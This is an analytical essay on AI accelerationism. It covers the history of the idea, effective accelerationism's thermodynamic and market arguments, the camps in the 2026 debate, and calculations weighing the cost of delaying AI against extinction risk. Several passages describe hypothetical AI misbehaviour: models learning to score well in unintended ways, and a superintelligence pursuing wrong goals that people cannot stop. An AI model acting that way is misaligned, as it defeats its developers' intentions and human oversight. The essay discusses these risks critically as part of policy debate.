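# Accelerationism about AI, doubts that politics can steer it, and why worried researchers still build it

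## What is accelerationism about AI?

Accelerationism about AI is the view that governments, companies and researchers should not slow the development of artificial intelligence or, in its strong form, that they should speed it up. The view is common in Silicon Valley, among investors, company founders and a circle of mostly pseudonymous online writers, and several of its best-known proponents have had influence in the White House. Some of its opponents expect advanced AI to wipe out humanity, while others think this expectation distracts from harm that AI already does. Many opponents share the accelerationists' suspicion that political institutions are too slow, too badly informed or too self-interested to steer the technology well. Some people who fear that AI will wipe out humanity and doubt that politics can steer it still work on building it.

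### Three separate claims

Accelerationists give two different reasons for speed. Some think faster technology is the best course for humanity, and some think there is no other course, as Andy Beckett reported in *Accelerationism*, a 2017 Guardian long read. *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the AI dispute that the South African broadcaster eNCA took from the news agency AFP, describes accelerationists as believing both that technological advance is inevitable and that it is good. It helps to consider these claims separately, because evidence for one is often not evidence for the other.

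The most modest claim is that the law should not slow AI. Someone can believe this because they distrust regulation, without having an opinion on whether faster development would be better. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, comes close to this view when he objects that small companies cannot afford to comply with safety rules. His objection would be much weaker against a law that exempted small companies.

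The claim that people should actively speed AI up needs more support than an example of clumsy regulation. Its defenders want governments and investors to act, for example by funding research or speeding up permits for data centres and power lines, so they have to show that getting the benefits earlier is worth whatever danger the extra speed adds.

Another claim is that nobody can slow AI. This is a forecast rather than an endorsement, so a person in despair about AI can believe it as firmly as an enthusiast. It also fits poorly with accelerationists' political spending. According to eNCA, Marc Andreessen, who heads the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and a group of allies spend lavishly on political action committees (bodies that raise and spend money on elections) that support lawmakers who promote AI growth. If no law could slow AI, they would be wasting their money. The most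 plausible defense is a narrower claim, that one country can slow its own companies but others will carry on, so the world as a whole will not slow by much. This version depends on how rivals behave, and it could turn out to be false.

### The vocabulary

Most of the dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, and the few frontier companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a halt of at least six months in training AI systems. The letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It did not cover ordinary software that filters spam or recommends films.

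Superintelligence is AI much more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but they aren't superintelligent because they excel at only one task. A superintelligence would also be better at science, persuasion and planning against an opponent.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so it may learn to score well in ways they never wanted. Even complete success at alignment would not prevent misuse, because a system that does exactly what its user intends would be just as useful to people who intend harm.

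Recursive self-improvement happens when AI does a growing share of the work of building better AI. A company's current model writes code and runs experiments for the next model, which arrives sooner and does more of the work on its own successor. Whether this loop speeds up or peters out depends partly on whether the models improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. It also depends on how soon the company runs short of things that software can't produce quickly, mainly chips and electricity. A fast loop would leave lawmakers very little time to solve a problem after noticing it.

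Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, for example under a worldwide dictatorship that never ends. The usual argument that AI poses such a risk is that if recursive self-improvement produces superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment, people may face a system that pursues the wrong goals and that they cannot stop. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. *Tech Strikes Back*, a New Atlantis essay by Nadia Asparouhova that is broadly friendly to accelerationists, lists leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind among the signatories.

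An accelerationist can reject this argument at several points. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but he has for years dismissed their warnings of existential danger as overblown. Others accept that alignment needs work but deny that this is a reason to delay AI development.

### History of the word

The word "accelerationism" comes from an argument on the far left about how to get out of capitalism. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked which path a revolution should take. One answer, from the economist Samir Amin, was that poor countries should withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari wondered whether to do the opposite and go further in the direction the market was already moving. They described this with a phrase they took from Nietzsche, "accelerate the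 process".

Deleuze and Guattari argued, roughly, that capitalism dissolves the customs, ranks and taboos that held people in place in earlier societies. They called this process deterritorialization, though capitalism also imposes new restraints. If the process went far enough, it might dissolve capitalism too. Two years later, in *Libidinal Economy*, Jean-François Lyotard took the idea to an extreme, notoriously suggesting that nineteenth-century workers had in some sense enjoyed the destruction of their old way of life. *A Marxist heresy?*, a review essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, places these books in the libertarian mood that followed the French uprising of May 1968, when rational planning by a socialist state no longer appealed to many radicals.

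Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, took up the idea in Britain in the 1990s and brought AI into it. He was the leading figure in the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of staff and students who mixed French theory with computer science, science fiction and rave music. According to an essay by Alex Williams in the journal e-flux, Deleuze and Guattari had advised some caution about the pace, which Land abandoned. Land saw capitalism as the real agent of history and thought politics and morality only got in its way. In his view, human beings were holding back a machine intelligence that would eventually do without them.

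Land also predicted, in the 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, that people would be too slow to deal with acceleration coherently. The closing passage, which Patheos' *Christianity and Christchurch* (2019) reproduces, describes a rush that ends in "terminal institutional paralysis". Land offered this as a provocation and did not test it. Yet people who want AI under control, and who would find Land's hopes repellent, now share much the same doubt about institutions.

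Roger Zelazny used the word "accelerationism" in a 1967 novel, but the critic Benjamin Noys gave it its philosophical sense in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010). Marx had written that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself, and Noys thought the French writers had replied by proposing to crash through that barrier, on the principle that the worse things get, the better. He meant the label as a criticism, but within three years two writers on the left had adopted it for their own politics.

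Williams and Nick Srnicek gave accelerationism a left-wing programme in the *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), which appeared on the website Critical Legal Thinking. They complained that capitalism had stopped delivering the future it promised, and that companies fought over patents and made slightly better gadgets while people worked as long as ever. They thought Land had confused speed with acceleration, because a society can move very fast along a path it never chose. They wanted the left to take over existing platforms, logistics and economic modelling and put them to common use, through planning and some central authority. They considered technology necessary for this but not enough by itself. Land replied in Beckett's article that self-propelling technology cannot be separated from capitalism.

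Their manifesto begins by describing politics as withering while crises gather speed. They concluded that the left should build stronger political institutions, whereas Land had concluded that politics should not interfere. *A Marxist heresy?* raises the fair objection that the manifesto uses one word for both speeding up and steering, which are different things. In the present argument over AI, people who want to steer the technology and people who want to speed it up can both claim to favour progress, but they may want opposite laws.

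"Militant accelerationism", the far-right strategy of using violence to hasten social collapse, shares the word and is a different thing.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in May 2022 with a newsletter by four pseudonymous authors. One of them, who called himself "Beff Jezos", announced it on Twitter and later admitted the announcement was partly a joke. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. The movement treats faster technological growth, above all in AI, as a moral goal. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, written by its founders, traces that goal to the thermodynamics of living matter. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many effective altruists regard AI as a leading threat to human survival.

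How much e/acc draws on the older philosophy is debatable. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, counts it as a revival of the right-wing strand, with ideas borrowed from Land and from science fiction, and observes that it accepts the capitalist market that accelerationists once hoped to break through. In a transcript of a March 2023 audio discussion, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon describes a few people who met in online chat rooms, talked about the meaning of life, and bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety. His account fits Asparouhova's remark in The New Atlantis that e/acc knew what it was against before it knew what it was for. Even so, both Jezos and a co-founder who writes as Bayeslord have said repeatedly that they support work on alignment, though they object to letting fear set the direction.

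### The camps in 2026

The e/acc writers are a small part of the side that wants AI to develop faster. Verdon has a commercial interest as well as a philosophy. The investor Joe Lonsdale introduces him in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* as the founder of Extropic, a computing start-up. The side's money and access come mainly from investors and executives such as Andreessen, who published a manifesto for technological optimism in 2023; David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar; and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. They believe that AI will benefit society, and they stand to make fortunes if it spreads quickly.

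Politicians who put the race with China first hold a similar position for a different reason. They fear that a slowdown at home would let an authoritarian rival take the lead. They are uneasy allies for libertarians, because a government that wants to win a race may well subsidise companies, restrict exports and tie the industry closely to the state. Politicians can also benefit from this position, since the committees that Andreessen and others finance give money to both Republicans and Democrats who promote AI growth.

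Some economists stress the benefits lost by delaying AI. A drug that AI helps to find five years late cannot help the people who died in the meantime. These economists draw on an older complaint about slow growth. Tyler Cowen warned in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that the American economy had begun to plateau, and in 2019 he and Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, called for a new science of progress. The argument against delay weighs gains against losses and does not require valuing speed for its own sake, so a large enough risk of catastrophe would change its conclusion.

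Opponents of accelerationism include advocates of pacing, who want to deliberately limit how fast AI capabilities advance without halting them, and advocates of a pause, who want to temporarily stop the training of more capable models. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, organised the 2023 letter that asked for a pause, and Bengio and Elon Musk were among those who signed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would destroy humanity. Accelerationists call all of these people "doomers", along with Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI because he believed it was not taking the dangers seriously enough and co-founded Anthropic. Anthropic now builds frontier models itself and is preparing to sell shares to the public, which Amodei's critics call hypocrisy. He is the clearest example of a worried person who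 keeps building AI.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon take a cautious middle position, talking about safety in public while working in Washington to keep regulation light. eNCA places OpenAI near them, as a company that speaks of AI's dangers while accelerating its development.

Another group thinks that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms, such as discrimination by automated systems, surveillance and the spread of falsehoods. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the technology industry, is a prominent member, and called e/acc's founders fanatics when it launched. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* treats both effective altruism and effective accelerationism as a thin layer of philosophy over the industry's old habits. People in this group may want tougher laws than the pause advocates do, and their reasons would hold even if superintelligence were impossible.

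Each side accuses the other of bad faith. Accelerationists say that the doomers are a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Asparouhova allows that the large laboratories may be courting government for this reason, or may have learned from the backlash against social media to meet lawmakers early. The suspicion is reasonable, but it hardly applies to Hinton. He has left Google, and his warnings are much like those of Amodei, who has a company to take public. Similarly, Andreessen's investments do not show that he is wrong about what AI will do for people.

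The camps are answering different questions. One is whether slowing AI is desirable, given what it might cure and what it might destroy. Another is whether political institutions could slow it well, or would act too late, on bad information, or for their own advantage. Someone who wants AI slowed but doubts that politics can do it well may oppose the same bills as Andreessen without sharing any of his hopes. A researcher who holds this view and has the skill to build these systems also has to decide whether to stay and try to make the technology safer from within, or refuse to build it.

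## Why do effective accelerationists trust markets and growth to guide AI?

The founders of effective accelerationism have two arguments for leaving AI to the market, which they usually combine. The first is that nature favours growth in intelligence and energy use, so people should help it along. The second is that nobody knows enough, or deserves enough trust, to steer AI centrally, whereas competition corrects its own mistakes. The argument from nature is more distinctive but much weaker. The argument for competition doesn't depend on it, and many people who have never thought about thermodynamics accept that competition is the better guide.

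### The argument from thermodynamics

Verdon studied black holes and quantum computers before he founded the movement, and he describes society in the language of those fields. He and Bayeslord published their reasoning in Beff's Newsletter in July 2022, as a list of points that they admit to having put together quickly. With a little help from their other posts, the argument of Beff Jezos and Bayeslord's *Notes* comes to this:

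1. Matter that receives a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of the energy and gives it off as heat.
2. Life arose in this way. Evolution continues the process, because living things that copy themselves use up energy faster.
3. Intelligence helps living things to find and exploit new sources of energy.
4. Companies, states and economies are larger organisms of the same kind. Capitalism is a form of intelligence, since it moves resources to whatever helps civilization grow.
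5. The universe therefore favours futures with bigger and smarter civilizations that use more energy.
6. People should further what the universe favours.
7. AI can add more intelligence than any other technology, and free competition develops it better than central control does.

So effective accelerationists think people should speed AI up and let the market find its uses. In *E/acc rising*, Michelle Santiago Cortés quotes another e/acc manifesto, which goes further and says the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped".

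The physics comes from Jeremy England, who was at MIT when he developed it. He built on a result about very small systems, such as a few molecules in warm water, that Gavin Crooks proved in the late 1990s. Imagine filming the molecules and then running the film backwards. Crooks's formula gives the relative odds of the two versions:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat the molecules release on the forward run, T is the temperature of the water, and k is a constant of nature. Releasing heat makes a change hard to undo. If the molecules release 10 kT of heat, about half the energy a cell gets from one molecule of its usual fuel, the forward run is roughly 22,000 times as likely as the reverse.

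In 2013 England used this to calculate the minimum heat that anything must release to copy itself. A bacterium divides readily, but the reverse almost never happens, so its division has to release heat. The minimum is higher for bacteria that grow faster or last longer. He later suggested that lifeless matter steadily driven by energy may drift, through many such one-way steps, into arrangements that absorb the energy unusually well. He calls this dissipative adaptation and thinks it could help explain how life began.

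The formula compares one change with its own reversal, so it doesn't rank possible futures by how much energy they use. To tell which of two different outcomes is more likely, we also need to know how easily the matter can reach each of them. Verdon and Bayeslord leave that out when they write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy. Even in the laboratory, matter doesn't always behave as they would expect. In 2021 England and several colleagues described a swarm of small flapping robots that settled into arrangements where their own motion jostled them least.

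England didn't apply his theory to economics either, as the philosopher Émile Torres points out in *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, a December 2023 critique in Truthdig. Torres complains that Verdon presents a highly speculative theory as established science. Crooks's formula is well established, but the claim that it explains life is speculative, and Verdon himself extended that claim to capitalism. Thermodynamics also doesn't set a pace for growth. Entropy rises whether a civilization doubles its energy use in ten years or in a thousand, so even someone who accepted the first five steps would have no reason to hurry.

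Verdon measures progress on a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. He explains it in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, an interview from December 2023. A Type I civilization produces as much power as the earth receives from the sun, a Type II civilization harnesses the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilization harnesses that of its galaxy. Humanity now uses roughly one nine-thousandth of the power that reaches the earth as sunlight, and the sun's whole output is about two billion times what reaches the earth.

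He likes energy as a measure because he thinks nobody can game it. Effective altruists, in his account, add up pleasant feelings, and could end up recommending a life of scrolling through TikTok. But a government could easily game energy use by heating empty buildings. Verdon and Bayeslord avoid this problem in the *Notes* by asking that civilization convert the energy into "utility", but then somebody has to decide what counts as useful, so the measure is no longer objective.

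### From what happens to what should happen

Even if the universe did favour large, energy-hungry civilizations, it wouldn't follow that anyone ought to help create them. Gravity pulls everything down, but people still put up buildings. Torres says any philosophy undergraduate would recognise the fallacy of inferring what ought to be from what is. A duty can't be derived from facts without at least one value judgment.

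The most common reply is that resistance is futile. A critic in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion among effective altruists, complains of hearing this whenever the fallacy comes up. Verdon made a similar argument to Lex Fridman, saying that people have to obey gravity even if they don't believe in it. But he weakened the argument by also telling Fridman that the future is not predetermined, that optimism makes a good future more likely, and that a couple of board members had almost brought down OpenAI a few weeks earlier.

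A subtler reply is that values themselves evolve. Cultures that grow pass their values on, so in the long run the surviving values will be those that favour growth. This may be true, but it doesn't show that those values are good, since conquering empires have spread plenty of values that hardly anyone would now defend.

Verdon's best reply depends little on the physics. He says that consciousness is precious and that life has to spread to last, because the options are to "grow or die". This supplies the missing value, an attractive one that many of his opponents share. The dispute then becomes a practical one about whether building AI faster makes conscious life more likely to survive. Someone who cherishes consciousness and thinks that hasty AI development could end it has strong reason to slow down.

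### The case for competition

The argument for markets starts from how little officials can know. Effective accelerationism's founders, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, argue in their *Notes* that society is a chaotic system, that information decays on its way up a hierarchy, and that officials rely on crude models of what a new rule will do. Friedrich Hayek made a similar case against socialist planning in the 1940s, arguing that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people and that prices put it to use without anyone having to collect it. On this view, thousands of companies and hobbyists trying different things will find out what AI is good for, and what goes wrong with it, sooner than any committee. The founders would like even governments to compete, as small "network states" that gain or lose members.

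They also appeal to a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they take to mean that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more within it. Suppose two companies each have half of a market, and one grows by 10 per cent a year and the other by 30. Their average growth rate is 20 per cent at first and nearly 21 a year later, because the faster company then makes up more of the total. If both grew by 20 per cent, the average would stay the same. Rules that make every company behave alike remove the differences that selection acts on.

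Verdon's other reason is distrust of power. He told Fridman that one of the biggest existential risks is a government and a few companies jointly controlling AI and using it to rule everybody else. He thinks this is far more likely than a machine takeover, because people with too much power have done horrible things many times. Engineers protect a quantum computer by spreading its information over many parts, so that a single fault can't destroy it, and he wants to protect society in the same way. He wants many people to have AI systems, and freely available models to stay close behind the best commercial ones, so that rivals keep each other in check. He adds that the demand for safety never ends, because somebody can always ask for another nine after the decimal point, and each one may bring a little more surveillance.

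Verdon doesn't deny that AI can do damage. He thinks whoever deploys a system should be liable for what it does, and that customers will therefore pay for reliable AI and for outside auditors to test it. When Fridman read him a proposal from Bengio, Hinton and others to devote a third of AI research funding to safety, Verdon called the figure arbitrary and predicted that companies would spend whatever they needed to be reliable enough to compete.

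The fear of concentrated power has better historical support than any other part of e/acc doctrine. A slowdown that licensed only the largest companies could well concentrate power further, and Verdon suspects that some of them favour regulation for this reason. His own company, Extropic, had just announced $14.1 million in funding to develop a new kind of AI hardware, which he presents as a way to end the industry's dependence on Nvidia and a few other firms.

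### Where competition fails

Customers punish a product that lets them down, but they have much less reason to punish one that harms somebody else, which economists call an externality. A coding assistant might work well for its users and also help criminals write software that shuts down hospitals. Liability is the standard remedy, and Verdon is right to want it. But legislatures and courts have to make liability work, so it's hardly an alternative to politics. It also fails when victims can't trace the harm to its source, or when the damage exceeds everything the company owns, since the owners of a company worth $10 billion lose no more from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $10 billion one.

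Fridman objected that markets often work with bad information. Verdon answered that this is why people need free speech. Free speech helps once somebody has discovered a danger, but it does little about one that even the developers haven't noticed.

Fisher's theorem is also awkward for e/acc because "fitness" in it means only success at growing. Suppose the slower company in the two-company example grows by 10 per cent because it spends months testing each model for dangers that its customers never see. After ten years at these rates, its share of the market has fallen from a half to about 16 per cent. Caution can dwindle this way even if nobody is reckless, because it costs more than it earns. Markets reward caution more when the danger falls on the customer, since people won't fly with an airline whose planes crash, though airlines also have to satisfy strict regulators.

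It also isn't obvious that many AIs would keep each other in check. Torres compares the idea to the National Rifle Association's claim that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. The idea is plausible where defence is about as easy as attack. For example, an AI that can find a flaw in a program can also help fix it. But even many well-behaved AIs can't recall a virus once someone has released it.

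The rivals would also have to stay close in capability. Verdon expects them to, because he doubts that AI progress will suddenly run away. He has spent years applying AI to physical matter and points out that learning about the world takes experiments or costly simulations, which would slow even a very clever machine. If recursive self-improvement did let one company pull far ahead, the market would produce the concentration of power that he fears. He concedes that current training methods favour a few large players, but expects the technology to correct this in time. If it doesn't, the usual remedy for a monopoly is government action, which fits badly with his call for a separation of AI and state.

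The case for competition is therefore strongest as a way to fix ordinary defects that buyers notice and to keep the industry open to newcomers. It is weakest for preventing the rare disasters that worry advocates of a pause, which would mostly hurt people other than the buyers.

### Would e/acc accept AI replacing humans?

Opponents often accuse the movement of not caring whether humanity survives, and the founders have given them some grounds. In the *Notes*, the founders profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Verdon considers himself a post-humanist and thinks consciousness will have to move into machines to reach the stars. He and Bayeslord compare attachment to the human form to the old belief that the sun orbits the earth. They add that humans would never have existed if every earlier species had feared its successors.

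Verdon was gentler in the interview. He thought people would most likely augment themselves with AI and live alongside wholly artificial minds. Fridman raised the argument by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, that natural selection will favour AIs over humans. Verdon replied that humans currently do the selecting by running the AIs they find useful, much as their ancestors turned wolves into dogs. This fairly describes a market in which people are the customers, but dogs never became smarter than their breeders. If companies let AI agents choose which other AI systems to buy and build, human needs could count for less and less.

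Supporters don't all want the same thing. A commenter in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* calls it a smear to suggest that Verdon would welcome a murderous AI, saying that he wants more consciousness in the world and trusts markets to align AI. In *What is up with e/acc*, one participant describes most supporters as apolitical people who like new technology and see a ban on AI much as they would see a ban on penicillin. Another replies that many supporters, including Verdon, see AI as humanity's successor.

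E/acc doctrine is probably best read as permitting the replacement of humans without calling for it. Its founders want any successors to be conscious, and they say, without offering evidence, that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out in evolution. For all anyone knows, a machine might compete better without using resources on feeling. If it did, a doctrine that ranks futures by intelligence and energy use would give people no special claim to survive.

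Truthdig's critic adds that prominent longtermists, who think that influencing the far future is among the most important things anyone can do, also accept non-biological descendants, as e/acc does. They disagree with Verdon about the risk, because he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at "zero or near zero probability". In the interview, however, he refused to give a probability of doom because he thinks the future is too chaotic for anybody to estimate one. If he's right about that, he can't know that the chance is near zero.

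### Andreessen's manifesto

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen published the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which made much of effective accelerationism appealing to people with no interest in its ideas about entropy. He lists Beff Jezos and Bayeslord among the patron saints of techno-optimism and shares their trust in markets, but he makes human beings central again. Gray Mirror's *A techno-pessimist manifesto*, a hostile reply, quotes his belief that the world's population could easily reach 50 billion and then grow further on other planets. More people would mean more scientists and artists, so Andreessen values growth for what people do with it.

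He also holds that innovation in a market system is "inherently philanthropic", according to Mother Jones, which notes that his firm has invested in dozens of AI companies. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, while nearly all the rest goes to the public, largely through lower prices. This is a serious reason to welcome innovation, but the estimate is an average over half a century of American business, based on productivity figures that leave out most harm to third parties. It can't show that a particular new technology will be safe. And if innovators keep so little, they will tend to invest too little, which is an argument for public funding at least as much as for leaving companies alone.

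Verdon goes further and has called charitable giving a waste compared with investing in start-ups, because a charity can't sustain itself and grow as a company can. But giving a mosquito net to a child whose parents have no money does a lot of good, even though it earns no financial return.

The manifesto's most aggressive claim is moral. According to The Friday Times' *AI, Silicon Valley Ideologies And The Meaning Of Humanity*, Andreessen believes that people will die if AI is slowed, and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". Calling delay murder doesn't settle whether faster AI would save more people than it killed, and by the same standard a company that released a dangerous system too early would also be a murderer.

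Andreessen is confident that such dangers can be overcome because he believes more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology creates. History partly supports this belief. Catalytic converters removed most of the poisonous gases from car exhaust, but American carmakers fitted them in the 1970s because a federal law forced them to cut emissions.

### The critics of the ideology

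Torres and Timnit Gebru regard e/acc as a new offshoot of the older movements they call TESCREAL, an acronym they coined for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their view, these movements share a dream of remaking humanity through technology and spreading across space. On a map of ideologies five feet wide, Torres would put e/acc about an inch from effective altruism, and both some three feet from researchers who study the harm AI does now.

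This helps explain why two groups that despise each other both talk about carrying consciousness to the stars. But it understates their disagreement, since one group wants governments to halt the most advanced AI training and the other wants governments to keep out. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* attacks the label itself, and notes that the subject is personal for Torres, a former longtermist who came to think the ideology deeply harmful.

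Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), whose writer is steeped in the older philosophy, dismisses the movement as a rebranding of neoliberal faith in the market. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) attacks the slogan "accelerate or die" on political grounds, accusing it of subordinating human dignity to a technological imperative presented as inevitable. The criticism is partly fair, since Verdon told Fridman that humanity could either join the acceleration or give up technology and go back to the forest, which ignores the options in between. The debate reached the journal Science in October 2025, when Chinasa Okolo contrasted AI accelerationism with the promise of "public interest AI".

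How far the people who run AI companies share such beliefs is a separate question. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, examined 14 texts that leading AI executives and investors published between 2017 and 2025. The doctrine is an excessive trust in technology's power to solve social problems. Pérez-Urbina coded the texts sentence by sentence for statements that support or undercut it, and for how the writers respond to worries about AI. One measure subtracts the total against the doctrine from the total for it. Another expresses the smaller total as a percentage of the larger, to separate one-sided advocacy from real argument. A text with 60 points for and 15 against would score 45 on the first measure and 25 per cent on the second.

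The executives held a wide range of views. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, they moved further apart, and enthusiasm for the doctrine generally increased. The enthusiasts tended to combine promises of utopia with claims that progress is inevitable. Another common habit was to acknowledge a risk and then propose more technology as the answer. Pérez-Urbina treats this as a tactic, and sometimes it surely is one. But technology can reduce risk, as seat belts do, so readers still have to judge whether each proposed fix would work. Pérez-Urbina warns that the scores are rough guides and don't measure private beliefs. The sample is also small, with only 14 public texts, all from people with products to sell.

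## How many lives does a delay cost, and how much risk would justify it?

The best case for speeding up AI is that it could save lives, an argument that doesn't depend on physics and requires little faith in markets. According to Our World in Data, 63 million people died in 2025, most of them from diseases that better medicine might one day prevent. If advanced AI would cure those diseases, then some people will die who could have been saved if it had come sooner, as people died of infected cuts in the years just before penicillin. The victims of a delay are easy to ignore because nobody can name them in advance.

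AI could also make people richer. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year takes about 35 years to double, and one that grows by 10 per cent takes about seven. For a family without clean water or a nearby clinic, faster growth could mean escaping poverty soon instead of in a generation.

These are ordinary humane reasons, and Andreessen's talk of murder draws on them. Whether they rule out a delay depends on how much danger the delay would remove.

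### The break-even sum

Suppose that AI will prevent every death once it arrives, that it may instead kill everyone at once, and that only people now alive count. Suppose also that waiting a year changes nothing except the risk. The United Nations (2024) put the world's population at 8.2 billion. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point therefore saves 82 million lives on average, while a year's delay costs 63 million. The delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by

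63 million / 8.2 billion = 0.77 percentage points.

Using different population figures hardly changes the answer. With 62 million deaths a year, a common older figure, it is 0.76 percentage points. StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2026) projects 63.6 million deaths for 2026, or about 174,000 a day, which gives 0.78 points if the population stays at 8.2 billion.

The assumption about medicine matters much more. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, the threshold would drop to about 0.08 points. Slow drug trials and crowded hospitals would spread the benefits over many years, but a year's delay would still push back the whole schedule, so the eventual loss, and therefore the threshold, would be about the same.

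The calculation also overstates the harm of delay when AI is very dangerous, because someone who dies during the extra year loses nothing by missing an AI that would have killed them anyway. If the risk is 50 per cent, the threshold is about half as high.

Counting years of life instead of lives can lower the threshold further. Most people who die in a given year are old, whereas the average person alive has about 40 years left. If AI cured diseases but gave each patient only ten more years, the average person would lose four times as many years to extinction as each patient would lose to delay, and the threshold would fall to about 0.19 points. It would return to 0.77 only if AI reversed ageing, so that an 85-year-old could gain as many years as a child.

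Some people also discount the future, counting a benefit for less the later it comes. At 3 per cent a year, a year of life a century from now is worth about a twentieth of a year today. That makes living for centuries much less tempting, while the next few decades, which an AI catastrophe would take away, keep most of their value. Discounting therefore usually favours caution, though it can favour speed if the main attraction of AI is a much better life soon.

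Counting future generations can change the answer most, because extinction would prevent the lives of everyone who would otherwise have been born. Counting one future person for every person now alive halves the threshold, and counting a hundred lowers it below 0.01 percentage points.

### Astronomical waste

In "Astronomical Waste", published in the journal Utilitas in 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined people settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each one, 10^23 people could be alive at once. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling it loses about 10^14 potential lives.

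This looks like an overwhelming argument for speed, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a sliver of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If a good future would last T years, a delay of t years is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than

t / T.

If T is a billion years, cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years. A one-year delay would be justified if it cut the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. The threshold for people now alive is nearly eight million times higher.

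The calculation assumes that waiting is otherwise safe. Nuclear war or an engineered plague might destroy humanity in the meantime, and a well-behaved superintelligence might prevent them. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these dangers against the risk from AI. If other causes have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, and AI would remove that danger, a year's wait has to lower the risk from AI by roughly 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Binder was surprised by how easily it could become rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. So even someone who cares a great deal about future generations shouldn't want to wait for perfect safety.

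### Barnett's reply to the longtermists

Matthew Barnett rejects the argument from future generations and wants AI sped up for the sake of people alive today. He co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, so he stands to profit if he's right. Even so, his arguments are among the most careful on the accelerationist side.

Barnett first points out that an asteroid could leave a dead planet, whereas an AI that killed everyone would presumably survive, and might build a civilization and settle the galaxies itself. He would regard this as a disaster for eight billion people, but not as the loss of 10^23 future lives. Some longtermists reply that the machines might not be conscious, so nobody would be there to enjoy what they built. Barnett thinks this assumes, without justification, that only biological brains can have experiences that matter.

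He may be right about machine consciousness, but he'd have to be nearly certain of it to overturn Bostrom's calculation. If there is only a 1 per cent chance that the AI civilization would be worthless, the risk needed to justify a year's delay rises a hundredfold, but only to a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. A conscious civilization could also be full of misery, or pursue goals that no human would find worthwhile.

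Barnett's argument about prediction is better. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty years, and hardly anyone would support a devastating war because of its supposed benefits in a billion years. He therefore asks for evidence that delaying AI would permanently improve the far future rather than just postpone a transition that will happen anyway. Extinction is unusual because we can predict with confidence that an extinct species won't recover. But we are much less able to predict whether a particular delay would prevent extinction, and our guess is no more reliable after we multiply it by 10^23.

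Barnett also argues that the same abilities would let an AI kill people or cure them. Yudkowsky has described an AI that kills everyone with molecular machines as sophisticated as living cells. Such machines could presumably also repair damaged organs. This is a good reason to expect large benefits if AI goes well, but it isn't evidence about how likely that is.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one, because he thinks nearly a billion people would die waiting. At present death rates the number is closer to 640 million, but his judgment still fits a simple count of lives, in which a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by nearly eight points to offset those deaths. He opposes a pause mainly because he thinks the risk is very low and delay would barely reduce it.

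He bases the second belief on the history of technology. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and he expects AI to improve in the same way. This is plausible for most faults, but not for one that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to fix it. Learning from use also takes time, and a reader objected to Barnett that people find it harder to adapt when a technology changes very quickly. The history is therefore a better argument against a halt than for going faster.

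### Could the medicine come without the danger?

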